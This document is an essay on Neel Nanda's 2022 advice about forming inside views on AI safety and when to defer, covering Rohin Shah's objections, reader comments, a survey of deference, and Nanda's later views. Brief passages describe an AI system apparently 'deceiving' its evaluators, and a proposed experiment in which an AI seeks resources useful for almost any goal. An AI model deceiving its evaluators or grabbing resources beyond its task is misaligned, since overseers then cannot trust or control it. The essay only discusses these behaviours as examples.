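The fourth claim doesn't belong in the multiplication because it concerns whether anyone can reduce the danger, not how large the danger is. A 25% chance of catastrophe would be a poor reason to enter the field if nothing could change it. Together, the four claims show at most that the work is valuable. In his one-hour exercise, Nanda asks for the case that AI safety is the *most* important problem, which would also require comparing it with other problems.

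*Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* expands the first claim into three more. The first is that an arbitrarily good language model would be as intelligent as a human. The second is that current techniques will keep improving with more computing power and data, because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. The third is that there will be enough computing power to reach human-level intelligence by 2070.

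This level of detail reveals gaps in the argument. It requires more data as well as computing power, but none of the three claims covers whether enough data will exist. Steady improvement also doesn't guarantee that a model will ever become good enough. You could add a claim for each gap, then examine whichever claim seems most doubtful in more detail. Nanda recommends starting with a five-minute timer and continuing if it's going well.

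Shah strongly recommended the exercises but doubted that zooming in is a good way for a beginner to build an inside view. He thought the hard part was choosing the right smaller claims. A beginner's first and second levels "are going to be bad" and will change over time, and even he and Shlegeris broke down the case for working on AI safety differently. He thought the technique was better for measuring an inside view, by how far you can expand the tree of claims before you have to defer. He also thought it was useful for extending a fairly developed view, because the top levels would probably stay the same for years and the claims at the bottom would be worth investigating.

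Shah's objection is a good one, because expanding the claims you already have won't necessarily reveal one you left out. A beginner who wrote down only Nanda's four claims could spend weeks on them without considering that people might deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe. But the exercise takes only five minutes, and a bad tree is still useful if you show it to someone who knows more. A bad tree does the most harm when a beginner becomes attached to it. In both posts, Nanda's only evidence of how well the exercises work is his own experience.

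### Understanding before evaluating

In the August post, Nanda also asks readers to separate understanding a view from evaluating it. He uses "understanding" to mean having a coherent model of how the view's claims support one another, and "evaluating" to mean deciding whether you believe it. He thinks it is extremely hard to do both at once. You may accept something that feels obvious and miss a subtle flaw, or reject a strange idea before you have seen its merits.

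Nanda suggests accepting doubtful assumptions while trying to understand an argument, to see what follows from them. If a step seems dubious, you can write down "this claim is actually valid" as an extra assumption and carry on. He also suggests summarising an article after reading it, which he guesses gives ten times the value for twice the time. A harder exercise is to imagine a world in which some claim is true and spend at least 15 minutes working out the arguments that would make sense of that world.

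You choose a claim, list as many counter-arguments as you can in five minutes, and only then evaluate them and discard the bad ones. The slides give these counter-arguments to the claim that AGI would want to cause a catastrophe: nobody has an economic incentive to build a dangerous system, alignment will be easy, AGI won't be the kind of thing that wants anything, and there will be "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time. When you sort these, you find that the last one doesn't bear on the claim, because warning shots affect whether people would respond before it was too late, not what an AGI would want by default.

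Nanda considers understanding other people's views much more important than evaluating them. Shah had trouble imagining how someone could understand a view without being able to evaluate it. He thought it would be odd if Alice understood Bob's view well enough to predict what he would say about new evidence but couldn't judge whether he was right. Nanda gave the example of people who expect AGI soon. He could see that their conclusion followed if scaling laws continued to hold, but he didn't know why they expected the laws to hold. He felt that he understood their view fairly well and could comfortably defer to them, but couldn't evaluate it. Shah replied that Nanda didn't understand that part of the view, though he thought the disagreement was mostly semantic.

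Shah is probably right about the word, since the part Nanda couldn't evaluate was the part he couldn't explain. Shah proposed a more modest version of the advice, which was not to reject an expert's view until you have tried really hard to understand it and make it work. Nanda was happy with that version.

### Whom to defer to, and on what

Everyone has to defer sometimes, so Nanda also gives advice on doing it well. He warns against deferring to people because they are charismatic, high-status or well-credentialed. He suggests asking why their opinion would be closer to the truth than yours, how hard they have thought about the question, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is much more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work and, as far as he can tell, moral philosophers get no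 comparable feedback.

Trust should also be limited to a subject. Nanda would defer to a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics, but not about how best to teach it to undergraduates, because the professor probably hasn't experimented enough to know whether vastly better methods exist.

These rules are awkward for AI safety. An interpretability researcher gets regular feedback on whether a technique works on today's networks, but almost none on whether AGI will cause a catastrophe, so on that question they are more like the moral philosopher. This makes the expert's advantage over a newcomer smaller, though the newcomer's opinion is no better for it, because the newcomer gets no feedback either. The smaller advantage is in tension with Nanda's suggestion in August that you could take a vote of five high-status researchers on every question.

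You can also judge experts more directly. *Epistemic deference*, a page of notes on the subject, suggests looking at their record of bets and predictions, or choosing a random part of their argument and checking it thoroughly. If three steps in a ten-step argument are flawed, checking three steps at random gives you about a 71% chance of finding at least one flaw, assuming you can recognise it. If only one step is flawed, the chance is 30%.

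*why should i have opinions about ai timelines* considers choosing an expert's view by rolling a die but rejects the idea, concluding that "mindful deferring" requires a serious amount of thinking about the question itself. How much you should defer depends partly on your job. One commenter on *Dangers of deference* argued that researchers who hope to make new discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on their own speciality, and should mostly defer on what is worth finding out rather than on what to believe. Shah similarly advises using senior researchers to decide what to think about.

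Nanda recommends developing an inside view mainly in your own area. As an interpretability researcher, he cared more about how to make progress on interpretability, and how it might affect existential risk, than about when AGI would arrive. Shah agreed that this makes sense once you have chosen an area, but noted that a broader view helps you choose one. He still thought it reasonable to defer to others when choosing.

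### Acting without an inside view

In the February essay, Nanda advises people to make the best bet they can with what they know and change course later if necessary. Gathering information takes time and effort, and more thinking can become a way of putting off a decision. He suggests that people spend perhaps 10% of their time in the long run on strategy and inside views, and more when they face a major decision such as choosing a career.

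He also compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, where it takes three to six years to gain an expert's understanding of one tiny niche, and he thinks AI safety is much harder. Someone who spends 10% of their time on forming an inside view would need 30 years to do three years of thinking. Most of their understanding would have to come from the other 90% of their time, when, if Shah is right, they will mostly learn about their own speciality. A person who follows Nanda's advice should therefore expect to keep deferring about the big questions for most of their career.

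Nanda says that some people needn't form an inside view at all. A research assistant, an engineer or someone in operations can find a smart person they trust, explain their situation and do what that person thinks best. He thinks the main drawback is that deferring may be bad for motivation. He would like basically every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda to get funding, including those whose agendas he thinks are "BS". They all need people to carry out the work, so someone can help by choosing the agenda that suits them best and deferring on whether it is a good one.

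Shah suggested a possible test for people in less technical roles who want to understand the arguments without developing an agenda. They would describe an experiment in which an AI pursuing some goal tries to get something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources. The description would need enough detail for a programmer to run the experiment today. This is quite demanding for an operations manager, but it requires no opinion on which research agenda is best.

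Nanda warns against responding to the difficulty with willpower, which he calls pushing the "Try Harder button". He says inside views take a long time to form, and that anyone who finds the process very stressful can leave it alone for a while. Shah asked how many people who try to form inside views have the kind of unhealthy attitudes Nanda had described. Nanda wasn't sure but guessed maybe 40%, and noted that the people who had told him about having such attitudes were far from a random sample.

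Nanda says community builders, who run groups and courses for newcomers, don't need inside views on hard technical questions either. Their job is more to help others form views. He advises them to "convey mindsets, not inside views", which means explaining the models they know, making clear that these are only models, and describing what other people believe. In his own conversations, he tries to say which of his beliefs he is confident in, which are controversial, which he has thought hard about, and which he is deferring on, partly to avoid information cascades.

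The mindset can also do harm, as it did to Nanda when he was a student. A community builder who follows his advice should probably also mention that it's fine to defer, and that the researchers they admire defer too.

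## How was the post received, and what became of its advice?

Nanda's essay got a modest reception on LessWrong. In 2025 it had six comments and 64 points, a total of readers' votes that gives more weight to established members. At least 44 other posts from February 2022 scored higher, led by *Epistemic Legibility* with 305. Two posts that also offered ways to learn a subject or form opinions on it, Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* and Holden Karnofsky's *Learning By Writing*, had 149 and 141. Members later reviewed more than a dozen of that month's posts, but not Nanda's.

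The essay did better on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it had 130 karma and 12 comments by 2024. The August follow-up reached 58 karma there. Karma is a poor measure of how much either post helped newcomers, because their votes carry the least weight.

### What did readers take from it?

One Forum commenter ran a community group and had started telling its members how important it was to develop inside views, but was finding it practically and emotionally difficult to form any. They were new to the rationality and AI safety communities, and the emphasis on inside views had surprised them. They had begun "feeling a bit like an imposter" in effective altruism and thought it low-status to lack inside views on the causes they prioritised, though they blamed some of this on their own anxiety. After reading Nanda's story, they thought it might be okay not to have decided, in the three months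 before they graduated, whether to move into AI safety research.

That is almost exactly the deadline Nanda had set himself, so the essay seems to have worked as intended for at least this reader. The comment also suggests how the pressure to form inside views spreads, since someone struggling with it was already passing it on to others.

The commenter wondered whether community builders should first work out which subjects their members need inside views on, since experts get much better feedback in some fields than in others. Jamie B, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which helps people start careers in AI safety, had been puzzling over something similar. Jamie thought a full-time community builder could have an excellent inside view of community building, such as how to design a programme and how people will respond to it, but that choosing between programmes that lead to industry, academia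 or independent research was harder. Jamie saw nobody to defer to on that choice, because the people on each path are enthusiastic about their own.

Jamie expected to defer most on the technical question of how to align AI. Jamie thought most existing views about which research will be valuable are probably wrong, and saw no reason to expect a community builder's view to be the exception. Jamie thought it better to support several agendas, perhaps treating them as equally promising at first and adjusting after learning more about each. Jamie suggested checking your understanding of a researcher's agenda by trying to predict their answer to a question you haven't heard them discuss. The first commenter thought it was enough for community builders to understand the mainstream views in this way. They also hoped that different builders would prioritise different causes, making it easier for the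 community to find the next good thing to work on.

An administrator of LessWrong already had a solid view that AGI was important and might arrive fairly soon, but not a solid view of what to do about it. Like Nanda, they thought all the promising approaches should get funding. But they still had to decide which posts to copy to a more specialised forum and which projects to encourage, and Nanda's advice to community builders didn't solve that problem. Offices and retreats also have room for only so many people, who have to work well together. The administrator wasn't sure the essay had concretely helped, but found it nice to see someone else grappling with the question.

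This is a gap in the advice. Someone explaining agendas to students can stay neutral between them, but an administrator with ten desks and thirty applicants has to choose. The administrator could still defer on which agendas are best, but would then need a view on whom to trust, and researchers tend to favour their own agendas.

Another commenter compared forming an inside view to planning a career. Since a career lasts about 80,000 hours, they thought it would make sense to spend at least a few dozen of them trying to form a view before starting. They acknowledged that people might end up just as confused and do what they were going to do anyway, but thought the potential benefit was huge. They planned to ask themselves, and perhaps other people, "How much have you really tried to form an inside view?" A few dozen hours is much less than Nanda had demanded of himself. But an anxious student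 could easily hear the question as an accusation and feel the kind of pressure that the post describes as harmful.

### Did the essay change what newcomers learn?

Several later works point to the essay, including Nanda's own. He wrote the August follow-up in an hour as a challenge to himself, called it mostly a compressed version of the February essay, and referred readers to the original for more depth. The slides for *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a talk that was almost certainly his, end with a link to further resources and an invitation to join self-organised discussion groups, which he described as an experiment.

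The essay also appears on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI safety for beginners. An October 2024 copy of the site's answer to *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?* lists the essay among several things to read, with the comment that it "could be helpful". Much of the answer's advice resembles Nanda's. It encourages people to read about other researchers' threat models (their accounts of how AI could go wrong) and compare these with their own ideas.

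However, the answer gives different reasons for doing so, namely that well-grounded models improve your decisions and the movement's epistemics (how well its members reason together). Nanda doubted the first reason and ranked the other last. The answer leaves out motivation and better research, so a beginner who reads only the answer will learn Nanda's method but not his main reasons for using it.

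Stafforini's bibliography also has an entry for Nanda's essay, with an AI-generated abstract. The abstract mentions the stress and the doubts about whether inside views are superior, but not the four reasons for forming one. An entry like this helps people find the essay, but doesn't show that anyone changed their behaviour after reading it.

Jamie B's praise could have mattered more, because Jamie helped to run AGI Safety Fundamentals, the introductory course Nanda had taken, and could have shown the essay to many beginners. But the praise doesn't show that the course used it.

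Another essay from 2022 had a documented effect. A data scientist in Finland wrote a long account of failing to form views on AI safety, in which she complained that a course curriculum described an AI system as "deceiving" its developers. She thought the human evaluators had just been bad at labelling images. The course's designer replied in the comments that he had rewritten the passage, and he posted the old and new wording. The new version says that deliberate deception is probably beyond current systems, and that simpler behaviour can also mislead an evaluator. There is no comparable record of what Nanda's essay changed, although it may well have helped people who never wrote about it.

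### How common was the problem?

In the August post, Nanda listed some unhealthy attitudes he had noticed, especially in himself. Most matched the demands he had made on himself as a student. People also reasoned that everyone around them seemed confident and so must have a great inside view. They concluded that forming one must be easy and that they themselves just weren't trying.

Nanda guessed that maybe 40% of people who try to form inside views have such problems. This is the only estimate of how common the problems are, and it is rough, based partly on a far from random sample. He thought many people find the task overwhelming, especially when it is tied to their status, social identity and career plans. Shah had asked because he often encouraged people to form inside views, and he said he would keep the answer in mind.

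The Finnish data scientist describes related difficulties in detail, though she doesn't mention Nanda and her problem wasn't quite the same as his. She had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' industry experience, so she could hardly claim to know too little about AI to have an opinion. She read and summarized two of the best-known books on AI risk, took the AGI safety course, and asked people what had convinced them. Most of the people she knew said they had always thought AI risk was important, which didn't help her much.

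Much of this is what Nanda recommends, and she did learn from it. She could now explain, for example, why a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically adopt human values. But she noticed that after each course meeting she felt relieved that the others hadn't "noticed anything". She had been taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right jargon and spoke of what "we" should work on. What she learned this way changed what that version of her would say, but not what she actually thought.

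This is a problem for paraphrasing, Nanda's favourite technique. Writing a summary that a researcher would endorse may show that you understand their view, but you can do it for years without finding out whether you believe that view. The data scientist was also afraid of both answers. If AI risk was crucial, most of her colleagues and teachers were wrong, and if it wasn't, effective altruism had made a huge mistake and she might have to leave the movement. When she finally asked her friends, they said they would still want her in the group, at least unless she actively worked against AI safety. She concluded that the expectation to have a coherent opinion came from herself.

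Sam Clarke, who had argued with Nanda about terminology, later surveyed people about whom they defer to on AI timelines, or when advanced AI will arrive. In *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, he said that respondents deferred to a wider variety of people than he had expected, and that more of them reported having an inside view. He suspected that the results understated how much people defer. Some of the less prominent people whom respondents named probably deferred to the prominent ones, as Nanda defers to Alice in his example of an information cascade.

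Clarke thought people with inside views might also have been keener to respond, because "it's cool to say you have inside views or something". Another Forum user, jtm, agreed that there was a lot of room for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make you look good. This bias can affect even an anonymous survey, because people may not want to admit to themselves that they lack an inside view. jtm suggested that the survey might measure whom people *claim* to defer to.

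These two effects can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 people have an inside view and all of them respond to the survey, while only half of the other 80 do. Then 20 of the 60 respondents, or 33%, have an inside view. If 10 of the 40 respondents without one say they have one, the survey figure rises to 50%, although the true figure is 20%. The same thing can happen in conversation, where people with opinions talk more than people without them. A newcomer will then think that independent views are much more common than they are, and Nanda describes people concluding from this that forming them must be easy.

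People may also not know how much they are deferring. Another Forum user, Emrik, argued that when someone gives you technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, you may think the reasons persuaded you when you just trusted the speaker. Clarke strongly agreed and said he had done this "loads" himself. Someone who has done this would honestly but mistakenly report an inside view in a survey.

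One of Clarke's readers proposed a test that would measure what people do and rely less on how they describe themselves. Participants would estimate the probability of a claim, see another person's estimate, and then give a new one. The researchers would compare the new estimate with a simple ideal, the participant's original odds multiplied by the other person's. For example, a participant who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and sees an estimate of 80% (4 to 1) should move to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Someone who moved to 80% would be deferring completely. The ideal is suitable only for a claim on which the participants have no evidence yet.

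### How did Nanda's own views change?

By 2025 Nanda had become a senior researcher and was running a team at Google DeepMind. He had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom had gone to work at major AI companies. His mentoring has probably influenced newcomers more than the 2022 essay has.

Nanda's hopes for his own field, mechanistic interpretability, had become more modest. This research tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, said Nanda had once hoped it would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Nanda now saw it as one useful tool among many for AI safety, and had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In December 2025 his team publicly set out the same shift, from complete reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability,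 which aims at specific safety problems and tests whether the methods help solve them.

Nanda had chosen interpretability despite big gaps in his understanding of how it would reduce risk. Three years of research then changed his mind about what the field could achieve. He had said that inside views usually develop this way, and the change also fits Shah's claim that you learn most about your own speciality by working in it.

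The change didn't necessarily make his original choice a bad one. A 5% chance of an achievement worth 100 has an expected value of 5, and a 60% chance of one worth 10 has an expected value of 6. With expected values this close, someone could be quite wrong about why their work matters and still have chosen well. But they would need the correct view to decide what to do next, because pursuing a complete explanation with a 5% chance of success requires different experiments from pursuing a useful tool with a 60% chance.

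Nanda's career advice in 2025 was also about acting before you are certain. He told 80,000 Hours that "you can just do things" and that people should maximise their "luck surface area", the number of ways good opportunities can reach them. He suggested writing publicly, contacting researchers whose work they admire, and agreeing to unusual projects that seem a little scary. He also said that nobody needs to finish a PhD if something better comes along. This is a more confident version of his approach after graduating, when he knew he could return to finance.

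He declined to give a probability of doom, the usual term for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Listeners would have learned little about his reasoning from a single number anyway, because someone who has examined every step of the argument can give the same 20% as someone who copied the figure from a friend.

### What happened to the thirty-year timeline?

The February essay contains one forecast, a "30-ish year" timeline for human-level AI, which would mean about 2052. Nanda gave it as an example of a view that had become more detailed. He based the estimate on the assumption, which he took partly on trust, that computing power was the main constraint.

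By late 2026 some prominent forecasts expected advanced AI much sooner than Nanda's example did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil, who expected a longer wait, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, which is still about 12 years earlier than the date in Nanda's example. These forecasts concern slightly different achievements, and none of the dates has arrived, so they don't prove Nanda's example wrong.

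Deference alone doesn't explain why people underestimated AI progress, because many experts with detailed models of their own did too. But deferring does make it easy to forget how uncertain a premise is. Suppose you give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years if computing power is the main constraint, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If you are 70% confident that it is, because people you trust say so, your overall estimate should be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that those people are wrong. If you treat their assumption as a fact, your estimate will be only 10%.

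Nanda had written down which premise he was taking on trust, so he knew what to reconsider if the people he trusted changed their minds. If confidence in the assumption fell to 40%, for example, the estimate would rise to 22%. Someone who remembered only "about thirty years" would have no particular reason to revise that figure.

The date also affects Nanda's advice to spend perhaps 10% of your time on strategy and inside views. At that rate, it would take thirty years to put in as much time as a short PhD. Someone who started in late 2026 would put in about 16 months by 2040, and only about four months by the start of 2030. If the shorter forecasts are right, newcomers will have to do most of their thinking at the beginning, as Nanda allowed for major career decisions, or defer to others on much more than he expected.
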